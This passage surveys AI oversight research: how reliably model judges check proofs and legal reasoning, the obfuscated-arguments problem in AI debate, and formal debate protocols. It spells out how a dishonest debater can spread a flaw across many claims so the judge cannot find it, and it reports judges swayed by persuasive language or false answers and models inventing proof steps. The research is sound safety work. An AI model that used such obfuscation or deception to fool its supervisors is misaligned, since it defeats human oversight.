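High agreement with human labels doesn't rule the problem out. Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on surface features such as length, punctuation and fragments of words. On widely used collections of paired answers, they picked the preferred answer 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stability under harmless edits doesn't protect a judge from deliberate manipulation either. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive language can lead model judges to give incorrect mathematical solutions higher scores.

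### Filling in a missing rule

Model judges can also supply a missing premise without noticing, as human readers do. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its set of 900 logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts and rules and asks for proofs of a stated conclusion. Every step of a proof must cite the facts, rules and earlier steps it relies on.

One puzzle includes the rule that if "operational" and "dispensers" both hold, so does "controlled" (the names of the conditions are shortened here). The model QwQ-32B had already derived "operational", and "dispensers" was a given fact. In its next step, the model concluded "controlled" but cited only these two conditions, which don't imply that conclusion without the rule.

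Language models that judged the step directly accepted it, but Wu and colleagues' formal checker rejected it. The checker uses a language model to translate each step into symbolic logic, then runs Prover9, a theorem-proving program, to test whether the conclusion follows from the cited premises alone. According to Wu and colleagues, the models that judged directly accepted the step because they assess plausibility and fill in the missing rule themselves.

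The mistake did little harm here because the rule was in the puzzle and the conclusion followed from the full set of premises. A lenient human marker might have let it pass too. The same mistake is dangerous when the missing premise is false, as in the flawed proof about the square root of n, which needed the premise that every increasing sequence tends to infinity.

Wu and colleagues compared each method's verdicts with those of human annotators. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they disagreed.

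| Method | Single steps | Whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 22.8% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge, with extended reasoning | 12.8% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| Formal checker, translation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| Formal checker, translation by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.2% | 4.8% |

The model judges did worse than the checker, even though only the judges had reference solutions. These rates combine two kinds of error, accepting invalid steps and rejecting valid ones, and Wu and colleagues do not report separately how many invalid steps each judge accepted. They describe a model judge rejecting a valid step because the step compressed several inferences into one. The annotators were four of the paper's co-authors. The puzzles suit a formal checker unusually well because a program generated them from symbolic logic.

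Judges are likely to encounter such gaps often. When models made mistakes solving these puzzles, they often cited too few premises or drew conclusions that didn't follow. In some of these proofs, according to Wu and colleagues, the models worked towards the required result and invented intermediate claims to reach it.

### Finding the first wrong step

A judge that rejects an argument without finding the fault may only be reacting to the conclusion. ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), therefore tests whether models can locate the error. *NCV* (2025) describes it as a set of 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems, from elementary word problems to Olympiad questions, in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Later errors don't count, because it is hard to say whether a step is wrong when it correctly uses a false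 earlier result. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a similar benchmark for science and logic, follows the same rule for the same reason.

*Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual score, F1. If a judge passes a fraction a of the correct solutions and correctly identifies the faulty step in a fraction b of the flawed ones, F1 is 2ab/(a + b). A judge that passes every solution scores zero because b is zero.

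Small models often fail to find the faulty step in a flawed solution. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B using only ProcessBench solutions that contain an error. Both models identified the faulty step in about half of the elementary problems and about a third of those from Omni-MATH, an advanced set. Guessing would succeed about a fifth of the time.

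Larger models do better, but finding the first error remains harder than labelling steps. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests judges on the work of AI agents that use software tools to carry out tasks. The strongest judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. One suggested reason is that an early mistake causes later ones that are easier to recognise than the original.

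*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) used harder material. Three frontier models wrote 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Reviewers found errors in 107 of the solutions, all of which arose naturally. Eight models, including one of the three that wrote the solutions, then checked them without seeing the right answers. On average, they identified the first wrong step in 26% of the flawed solutions and missed the error in 38%. In the rest, they objected to a step after the first error (21%) or before it (15%).

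The strongest of the eight judges, Fable 5 from the AI company Anthropic, flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and passed 96% of the sound ones. A flag on any step of a flawed solution counted as a success in that comparison. The weakest judges did barely better than chance.

The 26% figure is low partly because reviewers disagree about where an error begins. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists review most of the solutions, and separately had two models review all of them by arguing with each other. When both reviews identified a wrong step, it was the same step only 51% of the time. On the 19 flawed solutions where both reviews and the final label agreed, the judges found the faulty step 38% of the time.

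### Judging the steps by the conclusion

Human readers accept bad arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues found a similar effect in model judges by telling them which final answer was correct. This raised balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, from 0.64 to 0.80. But the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong final answers, where comparing the solution's answer with the correct one is enough to reveal an error. The study found no evidence that the judges caught more errors in the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error.

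Yeadon and colleagues then told seven of the judges that a solution's wrong answer was correct. The judges flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. Fable 5's flagging rate fell from 83% with no answer to 19% with the false one. In 177 cases, a judge had previously found the exact wrong step unaided, but in 98 of them the judge passed the solution when told its answer was correct.

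The effect also ran the other way. When the judges saw a sound solution alongside a wrong answer labelled as correct, they flagged the solution 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the new objections, they blamed an intermediate step rather than the conclusion, although the reviewers had found every step sound.

A judge can reasonably trust an answer that a reliable source has certified, but a supervisor then learns less about the argument from the verdict. These judges also presented their trust in the answer as criticism of particular steps. A debate judge has no certified answer, but if it commits to its own answer first, it might read the arguments in the same way.

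### Grading whole proofs

Many proofs have no final answer to compare, so a grader has to read the argument. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted subtle errors, such as applying a lemma without justifying it. Two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

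Agreement between the two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 agreement with the experts' grades, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the highest agreement was 0.53. Several models gave grades that were too high. With both the solution and the scheme, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many on average, and Kimi K2.5 gave more than two too many. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave about 0.6 points too few. The sample is small, and later models may well do better.

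Agreement improved when Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of each possible grade and then rate how fair the defences were. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Like debate, this method makes the judge consider a case for each verdict, but it needs a reference solution.

Model judges may rely heavily on reference solutions. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) used IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 Olympiad proofs with expert grades and reference solutions. The best cheap models were statistically no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at deciding whether a proof passed. A judge's high score with a reference solution is therefore weak evidence that it could assess a debate on a question nobody has solved.

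*QEDBENCH* (2026) examines the grading of university-level proofs. Model judges gave credit for coherent mathematics that had nothing to do with the problem, and rewarded invented proofs of impossible theorems. This failure is close to mistaking an argument that reads well step by step for one that is valid as a whole. Human graders traced the chain of implications from the assumptions to the conclusion and took off many marks when a link was missing or the argument was circular.

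### Length and distance

Accuracy probably falls as arguments get longer, but these experiments do not separate length from difficulty. Omni-MATH problems are harder than elementary word problems, so the drop from a half to a third could come from difficulty, longer solutions or both. *AgentProcessBench* reports that smaller models struggle with long, complex tasks, which does not separate the two effects either.

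If a judge checks one step at a time and rejects an argument after a single objection, it is more likely to reject a sound argument the longer that argument is, because each step is another chance for a mistaken objection. If the judge wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, it will reject about 55% of sound forty-step arguments. Raising its standard for each step would make it reject even more of them.

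There is less evidence about the distance between a step and the premise it misuses. The closest comes from *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), which tested models on students' solutions. When a student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to place the error much later than it occurred, but they showed no such tendency with calculation errors. A misreading goes back to the question, which comes before all the steps, so the models may have noticed it only once it produced a visibly odd result. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) also distinguishes finding the source of an error from noticing a later failure.

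But misreadings differ from calculation errors in other ways besides the distance between a premise and its misuse. A direct test of distance would insert harmless steps between the two, keep everything else the same, and check whether judges missed the error more often.

### Reasoning and outcomes in human-rights cases

Outside mathematics, good arguments are harder to define, and it is tempting to judge them by whether they lead to correct predictions. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.4 read the facts of each case, wrote a legal assessment and predicted whether the court had found a violation. Three senior law students then compared the model's assessments of 22 cases with the court's own and rated the thoroughness of each step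 on a five-point scale.

The rated quality of the reasoning was almost unrelated to whether the prediction was right. Across 60 assessments, the correlation was 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. Reasoning quality averaged 4.27 for assessments with correct predictions and 4.20 for those with incorrect ones.

The result shows that a supervisor could not have used correct predictions to pick out the better arguments in this sample, but it does not show that sound legal reasoning is useless for prediction. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The court found a violation in 77% of the cases, and the model's accuracy was between 77% and 82% depending on the prompt, so always predicting a violation would have done about as well. Some of the court's reasons also rested on submissions that the model never saw.

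Raina and colleagues also had three models rate the assessments. The models agreed with one another on thoroughness more than the students did (0.41 against 0.09, where 0 is chance), but their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). The models may share a standard that differs from the human one. However, the students' ratings were noisy, so even an excellent judge would have trouble matching them closely.

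One assessment shows how an argument can cover every expected step and still fail as a whole. The court asks in turn whether there was an interference with free expression, whether it was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim and whether it was necessary. In a case about printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners in Turkey, GPT-5.4 analysed lawfulness at length and wrote that the facts strongly supported a finding that the interference was unlawful. Such a finding would have been enough to establish a violation, but the model went on to the next step without concluding that there was one.

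## Obfuscated arguments: flaws that neither debater can locate

The prime-counting debate works because Bob knows which half of Alice's count is wrong. An opponent with limited computing power may not know. Researchers at OpenAI encountered this problem in 2019 and 2020, when they tested debate with people playing the AI systems. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, but not arguments whose flaws neither debater could find.

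### Physics debates between people

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first six months of this work. Two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not. One argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a clearly worse one. The debaters were researchers, collaborators and hired contractors. Their advantage over the judge stood in for an AI system's advantage over its supervisor.

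The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and that debaters could answer by reasoning. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed what happens but nobody on the team could explain why.

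At first, the judges were online workers who read exchanges of statements up to 350 characters long. Many were inattentive, so the team later accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement was meant to ensure that the debate questions would still be hard for them. But even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a free-form debate did not reliably reach the right answer. The team set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts within ten minutes and began changing the rules.

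They did this mostly by debating among themselves, looking for ways a dishonest debater could win and then closing them off. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work.

### Tactics that new rules could counter

In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could evade questions. For example, when an honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had an uneven density, the opponent asked what that meant and posed a different question. The team responded with structured debate, in which each debater supports an answer with a few short claims and may object to the other's claims. One disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round, and this repeats until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to settle. The verdict on the last round decides the whole debate.

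This structure made another tactic easier. A dishonest debater could make several correct claims that together gave a misleading impression, and the honest debater, who had to pick one claim to attack, would find nothing false. *Debate update*, a December 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, describes the remedy, which is for every round to also include the question of which answer is better, given everything in that round. The honest debater can choose that question and argue that the claims don't support the conclusion even if they are all true.

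Arguments that changed the meaning of a term partway through were harder to deal with. In one debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone displaces more water once the air has gone, but the total displacement stays the same, so nothing overflows. The debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice if the opponent challenged the claim about displacement, and that it meant both if the opponent challenged the overflow. Explaining this switch to a judge in 250 characters rarely worked.

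The team's solution was cross-examination. In debates between AIs, the system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack. If the copy says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step that leads to the overflow. If the copy says it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks and displaces more. If copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so in human debates, either the debaters went back and replayed the debate when an answer surprised the opponent, or a teammate who had seen only the earlier part answered instead.

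In theory, cross-examination between debaters with unlimited computing power extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. The practical evidence for it was a handful of promising examples. Barnes and colleagues also worried that training might become unstable, because each debater would have an incentive to be unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies, and the opponent is also a copy.

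Debaters also have to state probabilities when they are unsure, which creates an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose number was closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Irving and colleagues had already suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. Barnes and Christiano added a scoring rule that makes honest probabilities the best strategy on average. With a logarithmic rule, a debater who gives a claim probability p scores ln p if it is true and ln(1 − p) if it is false. The dishonest debater then scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true, but about 5.3 less when it is false. Over 100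 such claims, the dishonest debater would on average gain about 2 points and lose about 10.6.

A smaller change stopped a dishonest debater from repeatedly steering the debate back to the same harmless question. Debaters now lost a small part of their score each time they chose the next topic. An honest debater who knew where the flaw was could expect to regain those points by exposing it.

### When the honest debater doesn't know where the flaw is

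All of these rules assume that the honest debater can find the flaw. That assumption first came into doubt when Barnes argued both sides of a problem about water squirting from two pipes. The honest side reasoned that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say where. A judge might have preferred the perpetual-motion argument, but only by weighing two large arguments against each other, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

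The same thing can happen in a counting debate. Suppose both debaters know the total for a large range, but can only estimate the totals for its parts. The dishonest debater claims eight too many and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves. Neither half looks wrong, so the honest debater has to guess which to challenge. Each further split roughly halves the excess in the part under discussion. After ten splits, only about eight errors are spread over 1,024 parts, so the part that the judge checks is very probably correct.

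Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument has a conclusion that both debaters know is false. A few flawed steps make it invalid, but neither debater knows where they are, and the argument is too large to search. The honest debater also cannot convince the judge that someone would have found a flaw if there were one.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) had described a milder tactic, in which a dishonest debater keeps making plausible claims that take a long time to refute, until the judge runs out of patience. More speaking time would defeat that tactic but not an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater can't locate the flaw.

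### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. No one knows a practical way to find those primes with an ordinary computer, but fast tests can show that the number is not prime without finding its factors. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself.

1. The honest debater runs a fast test, which reports that the number is composite, and offers a two-step proof that the test is reliable. A certain lemma (a minor theorem used in a proof) is true, and the lemma implies that the test correctly identifies composite numbers.
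2. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X.
3. The honest debater knows that these claims can't both be true, because the test has shown that there is a factor somewhere. But objecting to the false one requires knowing on which side of X a factor lies.
4. Whichever claim the honest debater challenges, the dishonest debater splits that range again. A debater who could choose correctly every time would eventually narrow the range to a single number, and would have factored RSA-2048.

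Taken literally, the first choice is easy. A product of two different primes has one factor below its square root and one above. If X is below the square root, the claim that there is no factor above X is false, and if X is above it, the claim that there is none below X is false. The dishonest debater can avoid this by discussing only the numbers up to the square root, which include exactly one of the primes. Halving that range down to a single number takes about a thousand rounds, so the opponent has practically no chance of guessing correctly every time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that divides the numbers into several intervals and then keeps subdividing whichever one the opponent challenges.

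The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint against the honest debater, that the proof about the test contains a mistake somewhere that is too hard to find. The judge then sees nearly the same thing whichever side is right, a long argument that one debater says is very unlikely to contain a flaw and the other says probably contains one. Every step of an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step of an obfuscated one, so the judge can tell them apart only by checking enough steps to find a rare false one. A judge who could check that many steps wouldn't need a complicated debate, because the debaters could write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate human judgments could check every step.

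Barnes and Christiano do not expect RSA-2048 itself to fool a judge. The proof that the test works is short, and a mistake in it should be much easier to find than the factors of a 617-digit number, so if nobody can find one, that is good evidence that the proof is correct. Failure to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists, and judges could learn to reject arguments of this type.

The example also depends on factoring being hard. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies have told the US government about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that no AI company has publicly announced an algorithm that breaks RSA. A fast way to factor large numbers would invalidate the example, but a dishonest debater could still build obfuscated arguments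 from other material.

### Building an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for an obfuscated argument in formal logic. Let F be a false answer the dishonest debater must defend, and let A be any claim that both debaters consider 50% likely. The debater argues that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second claim is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because a false statement implies anything. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, and neither debater knows which.

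The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using two new claims, B and C, that are also 50% likely. This produces four claims. The arrow means "implies".

| Claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| B → A | A is false and B is true |
| (B → A) → A | A is false and B is false |
| C → (A → F) | A is true and C is true |
| (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and if A, B and C are independent, all four are equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there would be 1,024 claims, one of them false. A judge who checked one at random would find it true 99.9% of the time.

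The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help the case if the judge accepts it. After repeating this many times, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough useful false claims to support the false answer easily.

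As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. They drew their examples as trees, with the question at the top and the subquestions supporting the dishonest answer below it. In one tree, "yes" answers to two subquestions were supposed to show that something speeds up. A tree contains a flaw if the answers below a question don't support the answer to it, or if one of the dishonest answers is clearly worse than the honest alternative. At the early branches, Barnes and Christiano couldn't tell which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by checking every node. A commenter noticed that in a problem about a ball attached to a pole, the honest debater had spread doubt equally over the components, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

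The evidence for this is limited. Barnes told Filan that the team had not shown it robustly by experiment. They had written some of these arguments, "eyeballed them" and concluded that someone could get good at producing them with practice. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later wrote that obfuscation had emerged naturally in empirical work, but they cited these same debates, so their statement is not independent confirmation.

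### Honest arguments can look the same

A judge could reject every long argument that depends on all of its steps, but this would also rule out many honest ones. Experts often reach an answer through intuition or a concept they have learned to trust. To persuade a layperson, they have to justify that shortcut or replace it with many smaller steps, so an honest argument may be very different from the reasoning that led to the answer.

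Barnes and Christiano also published partial trees for honest arguments. They describe trees that had reached around 30 nodes with less than half of the argument expanded. Another tree, for a problem about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes, but only one branch had reached claims simple enough to judge. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had examined one particular node, and would have had to restructure that part of the argument.

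The disagreements at the ends of the branches were also very small, the largest being between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A dishonest debater needs to raise only a little doubt about each claim, because the doubts compound. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. Under the logarithmic rule, if the honest debater gives a claim a probability of 99.9% and the opponent gives it 96%, the honest answer scores better only if the judge considers the claim at least 98.9% likely, and few laypeople could judge a claim about the buoyancy of an iceberg that precisely.

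### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

The original theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the false step. Nobody expected real systems to have that power, but researchers hoped they would learn efficient ways to represent a problem and use these to guide a judge through an argument far too large to write out. Barnes and Christiano concluded that this was too optimistic. They argue that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class of problems with reasonably short proofs that a randomised procedure can check. In practice, the judge can trust an argument only if random checking would be likely to expose a flaw.

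An argument can meet this condition by being small enough to check almost completely, or by being robust, so that its conclusion is false only if many of its steps are. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* illustrates robustness with a claim that counts as established if most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and a debater says that 66 support the claim. If there is really no majority, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, and ten random checks will find at least one of them about 95% of the time. If the debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the majority, and one random check has a 2% chance of finding that error.

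Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind. Some of what a model knows may come from patterns in its training data. For example, it might have learned that a certain approach to physics problems usually works, without having a step-by-step reason. To verify this, the judge would have to go through the training data, and the debaters won't remember it all. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described obfuscated arguments as an active area of research, and noted that an opponent facing one can do no better than guess at random.

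### Objections and replies

One commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but the reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend in a debate. For example, a physicist may feel from experience that one way of setting up a problem will get messy and another will be clean. That feeling can be reliable even if the physicist can't prove it to a layperson.

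Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote the other's contradictions and unsupported statements. The respondent agreed that this works and said debate would probably run much like this in practice. But the method covers only arguments short enough to write down, so it can't fulfill the original hope of using a short debate to settle a question whose full argument is enormous.

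Obfuscated arguments may also be possible only in special cases. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, pointed out that the dishonest debater has to spread the error over many steps without creating a contradiction. This is easy with prime factors but may often be hard, and perhaps researchers could learn to recognise when it is hard. The commenter suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument against the primality test itself, to see what makes it difficult.

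The reply was that weak versions are probably common. In a task such as finding the best product, a debater can offer its best answer so far while knowing that more work might turn up a better one. But an opponent with more computing power can often win such a debate, and a supervisor can test the answer by giving the extra computing power to the other side and seeing whether the answer changes. Factoring is different because a search usually reveals nothing until it finds a factor. To show that obfuscated arguments are rare, someone would have to show that problems like factoring always have some other structure the honest side can use.

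The same post explores one way to use that structure. The honest debater multiplies two secret primes and gives the product to a fresh copy of the opponent, which hasn't seen the debate. If the copy claims that the product has no factors in a particular interval, the honest debater can prove it wrong by revealing one. The test works only if the opponent can't distinguish planted problems from real ones, and if the honest debater can create problems with known solutions. The second condition rules out some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, because creating one with a known solution is too hard.

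A commenter also asked why the copy couldn't just answer "I don't know". The reply was that repeated failures on similar problems would count as evidence against the debater, but only if those problems were about as hard as the original. The researchers didn't know how to define that similarity usefully, and were already working on a different protocol.

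## Debate rules designed to expose hidden flaws

In much of the later work on debate, researchers write down the rules of a debate, called a protocol, and try to prove mathematically that honesty is the best strategy. Since 2023 they have done this for three protocols in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power. All three assume a judge who answers small questions correctly. Under all three, a short debate cannot settle a huge argument if every step matters.

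### What the proofs guarantee

A debate protocol sets what each debater may say, what the judge checks and who wins. Suppose Alice defends a claim and Bob disputes it. The protocol is complete if an honest Alice wins whenever the claim is true, whatever Bob does. It is sound if an honest Bob wins whenever the claim is false, whatever Alice does. If chance plays a part, the honest side only has to win more often than not. In one of the theorems below, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and taking the majority result of 101 such debates raises that to about 98%.

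These are statements about the best strategies available to the debaters. They don't show that training will find those strategies.

The proofs also limit how much computation the honest debater needs, which the original theorem about debate did not. The usual limit is polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

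*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any yes-or-no question in one step without revealing how it works. Only the judge's questions to the oracle count as human effort, because a real person has to answer them. Debaters consult the oracle by predicting what a person would say, which takes no human time.

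The oracle also defines the right answer as whatever people would conclude if they checked every step of the work. A proof in this model shows that a debate reaches the same verdict as that full check. If people would get a step wrong, the debate can get it wrong too.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their 2023 protocol doubly-efficient debate because it saves work for both the debaters and the judge. Its simplest form has three steps.

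1. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check, including her predictions of what people would say wherever a step calls for judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and asks a person about it if necessary. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

Alice can't hide a flaw from Bob in this protocol because he can check every step himself. For an argument of 10,000 steps, each debater does roughly 10,000 steps of work and a person checks one step. The protocol works even for a conjunctive argument, where every step must be true, because Bob can find a false step and needs only one to win.

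Human judgement varies, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version with probabilities. Their example is a review of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results. People may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so Alice might predict that 75% of them would say a particular study has one. If Bob disputes this, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who say it has a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

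Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument, so the proof uses a number K to bound their effect. If every probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², so the method saves effort only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps. For a strict forty-step argument whose steps are all nearly certain, K is about 40 and K² is 1,600, so checking all forty steps would take less work.

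The number of human judgements doesn't depend on the argument's length, but with the figures in the published protocol, settling one dispute still takes about 20 million of them, even when K is 1. Such figures are often looser than they need to be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use different ones in the version they formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

A more basic limitation is that Alice has to write everything out, which can be impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of an AI system that solves a problem in 1,000 steps that it understands but people don't. Each of those might take another 1,000 steps to explain, so the full argument would have a million steps. The paper shows that it doesn't work for Alice to write only her own 1,000 steps and then expand just the one Bob picks, because Bob may know that one of the unexplained steps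 is false without knowing which.

### Assigning probabilities to the parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into sub-claims that would settle it.
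3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice earns a reward if these new probabilities imply a different figure for the original claim, in the direction she predicted. She loses the same amount if the difference is in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues on it in the same way. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

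Suppose Bob first gives a claim a 20% chance. Alice says this is too low, and Bob's estimates for the parts then imply 80%. On average, Alice earns 0.6 times the stake for that round. If Bob's estimates for the parts also imply 20%, she earns nothing yet, but she can pursue the part he has underestimated most. The stakes rise each round, so catching Bob late makes up for anything Alice lost earlier.

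Alice gains very little from an obfuscated argument under these rules. Suppose she divides a false claim into ten parts that must all be true for the claim to hold, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob can say that exactly one part is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. As with the lottery tickets, he can think each part is probably true and still be certain that they are not all true. Whichever part Alice picks, Bob will probably be wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that part the same way in the next round, he will be wrong by about one point.

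But a dishonest Bob can give the same estimates for a sound ten-part argument. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 points wrong about each part, which leaves an honest Alice little to expose. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable. An argument is stable with constant ρ if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when errors are introduced into the correct answers to its parts, in any pattern that makes each part wrong with probability at most ε. For the ten-part argument, making one randomly chosen part false gives ε = 1/10 and always overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 10.

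Alice can sometimes make an argument more stable by adding evidence. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a programmer defends a large change to some software with many tests. Bob may doubt any one test, but together they can still make it likely that the program works. If Alice can find only unstable arguments, she loses on average even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

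The guarantee is weaker than the one for doubly-efficient debate in several ways. It holds on average over many questions, so the system can still be wrong on some of them. It also assumes that Alice's strategy is fixed before Bob responds, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob for several rounds for each round of Alice's training. Their bound on Bob's computation includes the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts. This factor is about a billion for ten parts and has 90 digits for 99. The proof shows that a good strategy exists for Bob, but it uses the correct answers to construct that strategy, so training would have to find it some other way.

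An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the definition above.

### Checking one part at random

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in October 2026, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. It covers the same class of stable arguments. Bob now checks how much damage a few errors could do and then picks a part at random, rather than estimating anything.

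Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit on sensitivity. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Alice divides the current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. She loses at once if her answers don't support the claim under the agreed rule.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. She loses if it is above the limit.
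3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. It becomes the next claim to debate.

After a set number of rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer to it matches the person's.

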